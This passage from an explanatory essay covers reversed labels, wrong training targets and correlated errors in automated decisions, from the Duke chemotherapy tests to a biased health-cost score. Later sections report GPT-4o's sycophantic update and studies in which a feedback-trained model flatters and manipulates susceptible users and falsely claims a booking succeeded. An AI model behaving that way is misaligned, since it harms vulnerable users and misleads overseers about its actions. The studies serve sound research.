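Duke ran three trials in which these tests guided the choice of chemotherapy. By July 2010 the trials had enrolled 127 patients, with 56 in a breast cancer trial and 47 and 24 in two lung cancer trials, according to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the report of an inquiry by the Institute of Medicine, a US scientific advisory body. In the smallest trial, tests for pemetrexed and vinorelbine determined which of the two drugs a patient received alongside cisplatin. If the software for that trial had the pemetrexed labels reversed, it would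 have favoured pemetrexed for patients whose tumours resembled the resistant cells.

It is hard to tell how much harm this did. According to Duke's ethics board, the tests only guided choices among standard treatments, so a misdirected patient would still have received an accepted drug, though perhaps the less suitable one. The breast cancer trial was randomised, so the test may not have determined every patient's treatment. The Institute of Medicine says only that the tests had the potential to misdirect therapy. The labels also changed direction between documents, so a published list does not prove which way round they were when the software scored a particular patient.

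As with the scholarship scores, a reversal does the most damage when the test is good. A test that ranks a patient who will respond above one who won't 80% of the time does so only 20% of the time with its labels swapped, while a test that does so 50% of the time stays at 50%. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the Duke procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. If they are right, the tests matched patients to drugs more or less at random, and swapping the labels made little difference to the patients.

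The published successes should also have raised suspicion. In one later paper from the group, the labels in the figures were right for two drugs and reversed for two others, yet the predictions for all four appeared better than chance. If the method had worked and the predictions had used the same labels as the figures, the predictions for the two drugs with reversed labels should have failed badly.

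### Why the Duke trials continued for so long

Baggerly and Coombes began writing to the Duke team in November 2006 and published their concerns in November 2007. By then both lung cancer trials had begun, and the breast cancer trial started in April 2008. Duke's leaders thought the argument was about obscure points of statistical method, and they opened no formal investigation for three years. In September 2009, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) learned from a proposal for another trial that Duke was already using several of the tests on patients, and it contacted the university. Baggerly and Coombes's new paper appeared at about the same time, and Duke suspended the trials in October.

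Duke then asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. They reported that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find enough detail to repeat the work. The university restarted the trials in February 2010. The reviewers had also agreed with Nevins and Potti that the pemetrexed test was not in use in any trial, when it was. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a new report with his finding that all the samples used to validate the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests were mislabeled. Duke's leaders did not pass it on to the reviewers because they feared it would bias them.

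The trials stopped for good in July 2010. NCI staff had asked for the data behind the cisplatin test and could not reproduce its results. A Duke statistician later found the original measurements, which differed from those the university had given NCI. With the correct measurements, the test no longer appeared to work.

Duke later surveyed 162 researchers who had worked on 40 papers with Potti, and none had questioned a paper or asked for a retraction before the university contacted them. The Institute of Medicine concluded that Duke's normal checks would have caught many of the problems early or prevented them, but a separate institute had run the trials outside the usual supervision.

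The Duke case is not a clear example of an accident, because the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) records an official finding against Potti. According to Grens, in *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct*, the finding covered fabricated information in six grant applications and nine retracted papers. Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015) adds that Potti neither admitted nor denied guilt. Baggerly and Coombes treat the swapped labels as a simple and common mistake, but some of the other faults in the Duke data were not of that kind.

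### A trial with its two groups swapped

The other two reversals were in statistical analyses, so no software was using the reversed codes to make decisions about people. They are still useful examples because the researchers published explanations of what had gone wrong.

In December 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial by Hanan Aboumatar of Johns Hopkins University and her co-authors. The trial tested a three-month support programme for patients in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The paper reported that patients in the programme averaged 0.72 COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits over six months, compared with 1.40 for patients who received usual care. The correct figures were the reverse, 1.40 for the programme and 0.72 for usual care. Aboumatar and her co-authors withdrew the paper in *Notice of Retraction due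 to a programming error* (2019) and published a corrected version at the same time.

The data file recorded each patient's group as 1 or 2, and someone had recoded these numbers as 0 and 1 the wrong way round. The notice does not include the code, but such a mistake is easy to make. If 1 means the programme and 2 means usual care, subtracting 1 from each number makes the programme 0 and usual care 1. A colleague who assumes that 1 means "treated" will then read every result backwards.

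Swapping the names of two groups does not change the total number of hospital visits or the size of the difference between the groups. The analyst had run some test programs, but these showed only a variable called "arm", without group labels, so they could not reveal a swap.

The trial's other main result was a quality-of-life score from a questionnaire, ranging from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The original paper reported a difference of 6.69 points in the programme's favour. Swapping the groups back should have made this 6.69 points against the programme, but the corrected difference was 5.18 points against it, which was not statistically significant. The size changed because the team also corrected a second mistake, which they found while rechecking everything. They had given the worst possible score to patients who died after the six-month study period, when they should have treated those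 scores as missing.

The error was in print for about ten months and in that time spread to at least one other publication. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reported that the programme led to significantly fewer admissions and emergency visits, and later had to report that the programme did harm.

The researchers found the error themselves, though they do not explain how. They reported it to their ethics board and to JAMA, and two biostatisticians then programmed the main analysis independently. Johns Hopkins also introduced a rule for its trials. At the start and end of each analysis program, staff must compare the group assignments with a separate list from the trial team, and a second analyst must review the match. This check would catch a swap made in the program because the list comes from outside it.

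Aboumatar and her co-authors call the increase in hospital visits "paradoxical". Doctors would expect extra support to keep patients out of hospital, so the reversed result looked more believable than the true one. If the team had published the correct figures first, readers would probably have asked them to check their coding.

### A political scale read backwards

A 2010 study of personality and politics also reversed some of its findings. It relied on a codebook, a document that explains what the numbers in a data file mean, which gave the opposite of the true coding for political attitudes. *Corrigendum to “The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes”* (Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin, 2016) explains that wherever the study linked a trait to conservatism, it should have linked it to liberalism, and vice versa.

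The trait they discussed most was psychoticism, as defined by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. His questionnaire measures it with items such as whether you would like other people to be afraid of you. The researchers thought this resembled authoritarianism, which usually goes with conservative views, so a link between psychoticism and conservatism seemed reasonable to them and, they write, to the reviewers of every paper they published on the subject.

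The authors reused the coding in three later papers, so four papers contained the error. Corrections to these papers include Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi's *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* (2016) and Verhulst and Estabrook's *Correction to ‘Using genetic information to test causal relationships in cross-sectional data’* (2016). The same link appeared in all four papers because of one faulty codebook, though a reader might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The error lasted about five years, until another journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, raised the possibility of a coding mistake and the authors checked.

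The authors say that their main conclusion is unaffected, and the mathematics supports them. They had used data on twins to split the covariance of a personality trait and a political attitude, a measure of how far the two vary together, into three parts:

covariance = A + C + E

A is the part of the covariance that comes from genes, C the part from the environment that twins share, and E the part from experiences that only one twin has. Reversing the political scale changes the sign of all three, but the share that comes from genes, A/(A + C + E), stays the same because the minus signs cancel. For example, if A, C and E are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.06, genes account for 60% of the covariance whichever way the scale runs. The study's main question was how large this share was, so the reversal did not change the answer. In the COPD trial, the question was whether a programme helped or harmed patients,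 so the reversal of the data also reversed the answer.

### Why these cases give no rate

| Case | What was the wrong way round | What the output looked like | How long it lasted | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | demotion of flagged posts (exact mechanism unpublished) | an ordinary feed | in the system from 2019, with effects from October 2021 to 11 March 2022 | Facebook's engineers, from a surge in misinformation |
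| Duke | "sensitive" and "resistant" labels | ordinary drug predictions | from the first paper in late 2006 until the trials stopped in July 2010 | outside statisticians, who reconstructed the analysis |
| COPD trial | the codes for the two patient groups | a believable benefit | about ten months in print | the researchers, who do not explain how |
| Political attitudes | liberal and conservative | a believable link | about five years | another journal, which suspected a coding error |

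These cases prove that reversals can go unnoticed for a long time, but we can't tell from them how often that happens. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many reversals there have been, including those nobody has found, and how many systems and analyses could have had one. If people find only one reversal in a hundred, for example, four known cases mean that about 400 have happened.

Reversals that people catch quickly are also missing from the record. A programmer who flips a sign, sees a strange result and corrects it the same afternoon has no reason to publish the error. The times in the table are therefore not typical of reversals in general. They could be too long, because quick repairs are missing, or too short, because some reversals may have been running unnoticed for decades.

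Whether a case becomes public depends partly on who has access to the data. Baggerly and Coombes could investigate the Duke tests because the cell measurements were public, and medical and scientific journals have an established way of publishing corrections. A company can repair its own software without telling anyone. The Facebook fault became known because a journalist obtained an internal report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 197* lists four press reports about the fault, but Protocol and The Drum both relied on The Verge for their accounts of the internal report, so the four are not all independent.

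For the same reason, the last column of the table cannot show which kind of supervision works best. Outside statisticians exposed the reversed labels at Duke, but nobody has counted the reversals that outside statisticians missed in data they examined. The hardest reversals to find are probably those that produce the expected result in data only one organisation can see, so a list of known cases will contain very few of them.

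## Systems that pursued the wrong target successfully

Most of the reversals described so far came from mistakes a person could find and correct, such as a swapped label or a misread codebook. When the target is wrong, the code contains no such mistake, and the system does well on its makers' tests because those tests measure the same wrong thing. To find the fault, someone has to think of comparing the output with a different measure.

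### A pneumonia model and patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which learn from examples but are very hard for people to read. On one set of patients, a neural network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The project's researchers still decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients.

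The reason was that another program had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

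The records therefore showed the chance of dying after treatment, but hospitals needed to know the chance of dying without it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care. If all of them go to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5%. A model trained on these records predicts 5%, ranks the patients as low-risk and recommends sending them home, where 20% would die.

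Developers usually test a model on patients they kept out of its training. That test could not have exposed the asthma rule, because hospitals had given the asthma patients in the test group the same intensive care. A model that had learned the rule would have predicted their survival better than one that had not. The team found the rule only because the program that learned it, though less accurate, produced rules people could read.

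Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks had also learned the rule, although nobody found it by looking inside one. They are probably right, since even logistic regression had learned it. The team knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but could not tell what else needed removing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

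About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds together the effects of each measurement and of a few pairs of measurements, and each effect has its own graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, but it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This time an expert could delete or redraw the asthma graph without changing the others. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, and the researchers suspect these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

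In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual hospital care. The same prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. The neural networks harmed no patients, because the team never put them into a clinical trial.

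### A health score that predicted spending

A similar fault did reach patients through a commercial score that American health systems use to choose people for care-management programmes. These programmes give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

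*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were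 equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, any model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

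Predicting cost was reasonable in some ways, because the programmes are partly meant to save money and insurers already have good records of what they spend. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so a score with this fault could still do well in the industry's own comparison.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

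| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients who were both expensive and ill, and a health system could have defended using any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The 26.7% figure is probably a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what changing the target could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when the prediction is made.

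Doctors could have corrected some of this, because they saw information from each patient's records and helped decide who joined. Black patients made up 19.2% of the programme. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient attended, so these figures test human judgement less directly than experiments on people who check algorithms.

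Outside researchers can rarely find such a fault, because companies keep their algorithms private. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same data and training method but tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

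### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

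OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

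Adding a useful signal to the reward can change which answer wins. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.85 to 0.675. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Neither signal has the wrong sign, and both contain useful information.

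The update passed most of its checks before release. Results on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

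OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the good test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had completed the release by Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

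In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI, called this post relatively thin. The second, on 2 May, gave details of the tests and the decision to release. Both posts are the company's own account, and in the second OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

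In 2019, the people who read the output of OpenAI's reversed model had no way to report what they saw. In 2025, the testers did report their unease, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when their impressions conflicted with its measurements. It now promises to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is an impression and the user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, which will help with that problem but not with problems nobody has identified yet.

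### Training a model on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) reports controlled experiments on training a model with users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like the best-rated conversations and less like the worst-rated ones, then used the new model in the next round.

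Researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble. Users discussed personal problems, asked for a booking, wanted advice about a risky decision or talked about politics. When users asked for a booking, the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly in all four kinds of conversation. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take a small dose before a critic's visit, confirmed a restaurant table it had failed to book, and encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

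At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. That is unrealistic for personal problems, since many people would rate honest advice higher. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement, and gave the model notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage the susceptible users and to give the others sensible advice. In one comparison, a user called Mateo wrote that he kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model praised him for facing the problem when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

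Average ratings would not reveal this. Among 1,000 users, about 20 would receive harmful replies and would tend to rate them highly. A company comparing the old and new models would see slightly higher satisfaction and no increase in complaints.

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the harm harder to detect, because test scores improved but the model still gave harmful replies to people with personal problems, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

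The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it replaced one fault with another. The model stopped claiming to have made bookings and began to discourage users from wanting them. It told one person who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested starting with a trailer. A reviewer who read only that exchange might see nothing wrong.

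Models that learned harmful behaviour on one topic consistently showed it on other topics of the same kind, and often in different kinds of conversation too. But the behaviour did not show up reliably in general-purpose tests, so a developer would need to examine conversations like those used in training.

The users were simulated and may have been easier to manipulate than real people. The researchers also chose situations likely to cause trouble, so their results do not show how often a commercial system would behave this way. They argue that, given the 2% result, it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic, because a few susceptible people are enough. That is a fair point about whether the model can learn to pick people out, but it depends on real users leaving clues as clear as the notes in the experiment. The model had a little more trouble telling users apart when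 the clues were subtler.

### When better answers also carry a bias

In those experiments, the simulated users wanted the harmful replies. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training on preferences can also strengthen a bias the judges do not want. People who compare two answers record which is better but not why, so if the better answers also tend to have some irrelevant feature, training can reward that feature too.

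The researchers deliberately built a model with this problem from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. When a question contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, each about half the time. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 questions and had a larger model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then paired the top and bottom answers to each question for training.

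When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. In the training pairs, however, only the better answer contained "AI" in 41% of cases, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. A reward model trained on the pairs then chose the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new comparisons between similar answers.

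The word appeared in 19.4% of the model's answers before the main training and in practically all of them afterwards. GPT-4.1 also rated the new answers better than the old ones, so a developer who measured only quality would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

The bias can grow without any further training of the language model. Many systems write several answers and return the one with the highest score. In a version of the experiment without the trigger words, 45.4% of single answers contained "AI". If the system always picked such an answer when it had one, the share among N answers would be

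1 − (1 − 0.454)^N

which is 70% for two answers and 91% for four. Hahm and colleagues measured 65% and 82%, a little lower because the biased answer was not always the best, and 97% for sixteen.

The bias grew less when it was less closely linked to answer quality. When biased answers were only slightly better, choosing from sixteen answers raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. The method also strengthened nine other biases that the researchers built in, including sexism, praise for Tesla and a concern with the model's own survival.

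The effect carried over to three other collections of questions, partly because "can you" is a common phrase. It also appeared in two ordinary small models that had never had the fault, after the researchers trained them with reward models based on the biased comparisons. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much less than in the model built for the experiment. In another test, the researchers mixed biased pairs into an ordinary set of human preferences. When these pairs made up 5% of the set, the resulting reward model was about as biased as one trained on the original biased data.

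Using a different reward model did not solve the problem. Four reward models from other developers all gave higher scores to text without "AI", but choosing answers by those scores still increased the bias, because the answers that contained the word were better in other ways. Three reward models designed to resist this kind of error did little better in the main training. With one, the bias reached 100% while the new answers beat the old ones more than 90% of the time. With the other two, the bias was lower, at 59% and 67%, but the new answers won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The researchers also tried to detect the problem by looking for two distinct clusters of answers, but this method wrongly flagged 56% of the prompts without the trigger words.

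The model does not need to know that it is in training to tamper with it, although the word "tampering" suggests intent. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and bias, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. But they cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed an unintended political bias.

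## Why one system's errors repeat across cases

If a hospital had used the pneumonia model from the 1990s to decide whom to admit, the model would have understated the danger for every patient with asthma. A fixed rule treats like cases alike, so a fault in the rule affects every case that has the feature that triggers it, which here is a history of asthma.

Doctors who decide for themselves make mistakes too, but one tired doctor's mistake does not cause a colleague in another town to make one. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a lawyer's warning to businesses about their insurance, similarly contrasts a professional's mistaken judgment, which affects one matter, with that of an AI system in a company's workflow, which may be repeated across all the company's customers before anyone notices.

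Both arrangements can produce the same number of errors on average. They differ in how far the actual number can stray from that average.

### Counting errors when cases are linked

Suppose an office decides n cases, and each has a probability p of a wrong decision. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors have anything to do with one another. The variance, which measures how widely the number can spread around that average, is

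variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]

The correlation between errors in two cases, c, is 0 if an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 if the two decisions are always both right or both wrong. If one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is p + c(1 − p), where p is the chance that any one decision is wrong.

The table uses 10,000 cases and an error probability of 1%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives a typical distance from the average.

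| Correlation c | Average errors | Standard deviation | If one case is wrong, chance that another is | An arrangement with this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1% | a separate 1% chance of a slip in each case |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2% | 100 officials with 100 cases each, and a 1% chance for each official of getting them all wrong |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 11% | a 1-in-11 chance of a fault that affects about 1,090 cases |
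| 1 | 100 | 995 | 100% | a 1-in-100 chance of a fault that affects all 10,000 cases |

If errors are uncorrelated, the office will almost always make between 70 and 130 of them. If their correlation is 1, it has a 99% chance of making none and a 1% chance of making 10,000, so it never makes its average of 100.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect because 10,000 cases form almost 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. A correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance.

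### What is uncertain about a program

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but its errors can still be correlated, because nobody knows before an office starts using it whether it has a fault that would affect many cases. In the table's third arrangement, the chance of such a fault is 1 in 11. If the fault exists, it already determines which 1,090 or so people will get a wrong decision, and running the program again would harm the same people. Someone who applies again the next year with the same details gets the same wrong answer, whereas in an office with many officials the second application might reach a different official.

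An "error rate of 1%" can therefore describe two different programs. One definitely has a fault, and 1 case in 100 triggers it. If cases arrive at random, about 100 of the 10,000 will be wrong, with a standard deviation of 10, as in the first row of the table. The other program has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes it wrong about everyone. Testers can estimate the first program's rate from past cases if they know the right answers. They can't estimate the second program's rate this way, because they have only one program to test, and it either has the fault or doesn't.

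The average also doesn't show how unevenly the first program's errors are distributed. The program makes a wrong decision for everyone who meets its trigger and for no one else.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a chatbot may answer a question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next. But a tendency that comes from its training, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, can appear in conversations with millions of people.

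The office in the second row, where 100 officials share the work, is in between. If the error is reading a scale backwards, there is a 63% chance that at least one official makes it, compared with a 1% chance of a fault in the last row. But the chance that more than five make it is only about 1 in 2,000. An office with many officials will therefore often make some wrong decisions but hardly ever thousands, while a single program will usually make none but can make far more if it has a fault.

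### Bias, noise and the part that remains

Replacing many people with one program removes the scatter in their decisions and keeps whatever error the program applies to everyone. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation that he and his co-authors use in their book *Noise*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Each error is the bias b plus a deviation d, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average zero by definition, so the middle term also averages zero. The average squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², which is bias squared plus noise squared.

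Kahneman became interested in noise after seeing how much underwriters, who set insurance premiums, disagreed about the same case. Executives had expected their judgments to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Suppose the correct premium for a policy is $1,000, and five underwriters quote $900, $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 and $1,300. The average quote is $1,100, so the bias is $100 and its square is 10,000. The noise squared is 20,000. Adding the two gives a mean squared error of 30,000.

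If a program replaces all five and always quotes $1,100, the mean squared error falls by two-thirds, to 10,000. But every customer now pays $100 too much, including those whose underwriter would have quoted less. The total overcharge on five policies is the same $500 as with the underwriters.

The shared part of the error matters even more over many cases. A bias of $100 per policy adds up to $1 million over 10,000 policies. The noise of about $141 per policy would typically move that total by only about $14,000 in either direction, because high and low quotes mostly cancel out. A company that removed all the noise would price individual policies more accurately but still overcharge its customers by about $1 million in total.

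The program may also have a different bias from the people it replaces. If it always quotes $1,200, its mean squared error is 40,000, higher than that of the five inconsistent underwriters. It does better only if its bias is below about $173.

A shared rule has the same effect even without a computer. Kahneman's example of a simple rule is the Apgar score, a short checklist for judging a newborn's health, which he says removes noise among doctors almost perfectly. If the checklist gave too little weight to some danger sign, doctors who followed it would all tend to miss the same babies. Rules must also be binding to remove noise. American sentencing guidelines narrowed the differences between judges, but the differences returned to roughly their earlier level once the guidelines became advisory in 2005.

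Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, expects algorithms to remove noise from government agencies' decisions and perhaps to correct some mental shortcuts. But an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if past discrimination affects either its inputs or the thing it predicts. The health score that predicted spending was very consistent but had a fault of this kind.

### If the average number of errors stays the same

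The expected number of errors, np, does not depend on the correlation c. If every error does the same harm, 100 scattered errors are as bad as a 1% chance of 10,000 errors. Each applicant's risk is 1% either way. On this view, an office should pick the method with the lower error rate and ignore correlation.

Algorithms often make fewer errors than people. In the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%, according to a summary of Sunstein's work by the blog Conversable Economist. At those rates, the formulas would make 500 fewer errors on average in 10,000 cases. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should ask whether people or digital algorithms would do a particular task better, not whether the algorithm is perfect.

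This argument is correct if p includes every way of going wrong. Studies that compare formulas with people usually test a formula that is working as intended, so their error rates leave out the chance that someone later installs it with its scale reversed. Suppose the decisions are yes or no, and a reversal turns every right answer into a wrong one. A formula that is normally right 73% of the time would then be right 27% of the time. If there is a probability q of a reversal that nobody repairs, its expected accuracy is

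0.73 − 0.46q

which falls to the clinicians' 68% when q is about 11%. That would be a very high risk of reversal, so the formula keeps most of its advantage under more ordinary assumptions. Its lead would disappear much sooner if the difference in accuracy were one percentage point instead of five.

### Errors that people share

The row with no correlation also makes human deciders look better than they are, because people who went to the same schools, read the same manuals or hold the same prejudices tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein discusses a study of American judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. Judges in general did poorly with the highest-risk defendants, which he attributes to an error he calls "Current Offense Bias". The strictest judges could have kept the present reduction in crime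 while jailing only 48.2% as many people, if they had applied their extra strictness only to the riskiest defendants. Sunstein describes the algorithm in the study as less biased than the judges and free of noise.

Even a small shared cause of error greatly increases the standard deviation. Suppose that half of an office's 1% risk comes from a training course, which has a 0.5% chance of teaching every official to read the scale backwards, and the rest comes from separate slips. The correlation is then about 0.5 and the standard deviation about 700, much closer to the single program's 995 than to the 10 for independent errors. If the course accounts for only a hundredth of the risk, the standard deviation is still about 100. Replacing a program with a group of people therefore does little to make errors independent if the same course, form or guideline misleads them all.

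People working separately can also make similar errors because they have the same information. Conversable Economist describes a competition in which 160 teams used data on thousands of families to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. None of the predictions was very accurate, and the organisers found that the predictions were "much better at predicting each other than at predicting the truth". The teams used varied methods, including machine learning, so this is only indirect evidence about officials who judge cases in person. Some of the agreement may also arise because careful forecasters all stay close to the average when data contain little useful information.

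Still, human errors only partly overlap. Conversable Economist also reports Sunstein's point that the best 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in bail decisions, apparently because they used information it did not have. A defendant whom most judges would misjudge therefore has some chance of getting a judge who decides correctly, a chance that a single program does not offer.

Combining deciders is also useful because they differ. In a hypothetical example from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, a dermatologist and a program are each 90% accurate at recognising skin cancer but make different mistakes. If a patient has a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer, only the cancers that both miss go undetected. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 they miss the same 10%, so the second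 opinion adds nothing.

### Finding and repairing a repeated fault

Correlation between errors can even reduce the expected harm if people find the fault quickly. For the program with a 1% chance of being wrong about everyone, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to 10 if staff would notice the fault after 1,000 cases and repair it. A hundred unrelated errors have no common cause to repair, and staff may never find most of them.

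A consistent error is also easier to investigate than scattered ones. In their shooting-range example, Kahneman and colleagues observe that anyone who has seen a team's shots cluster to one side can predict where the next will land, which isn't possible with scattered shots, and will look for a cause. Conversable Economist adds that algorithms specify reasons for a decision, which makes the decision easier to evaluate. This is true of a short rule or a points system, but much less so of a neural network.

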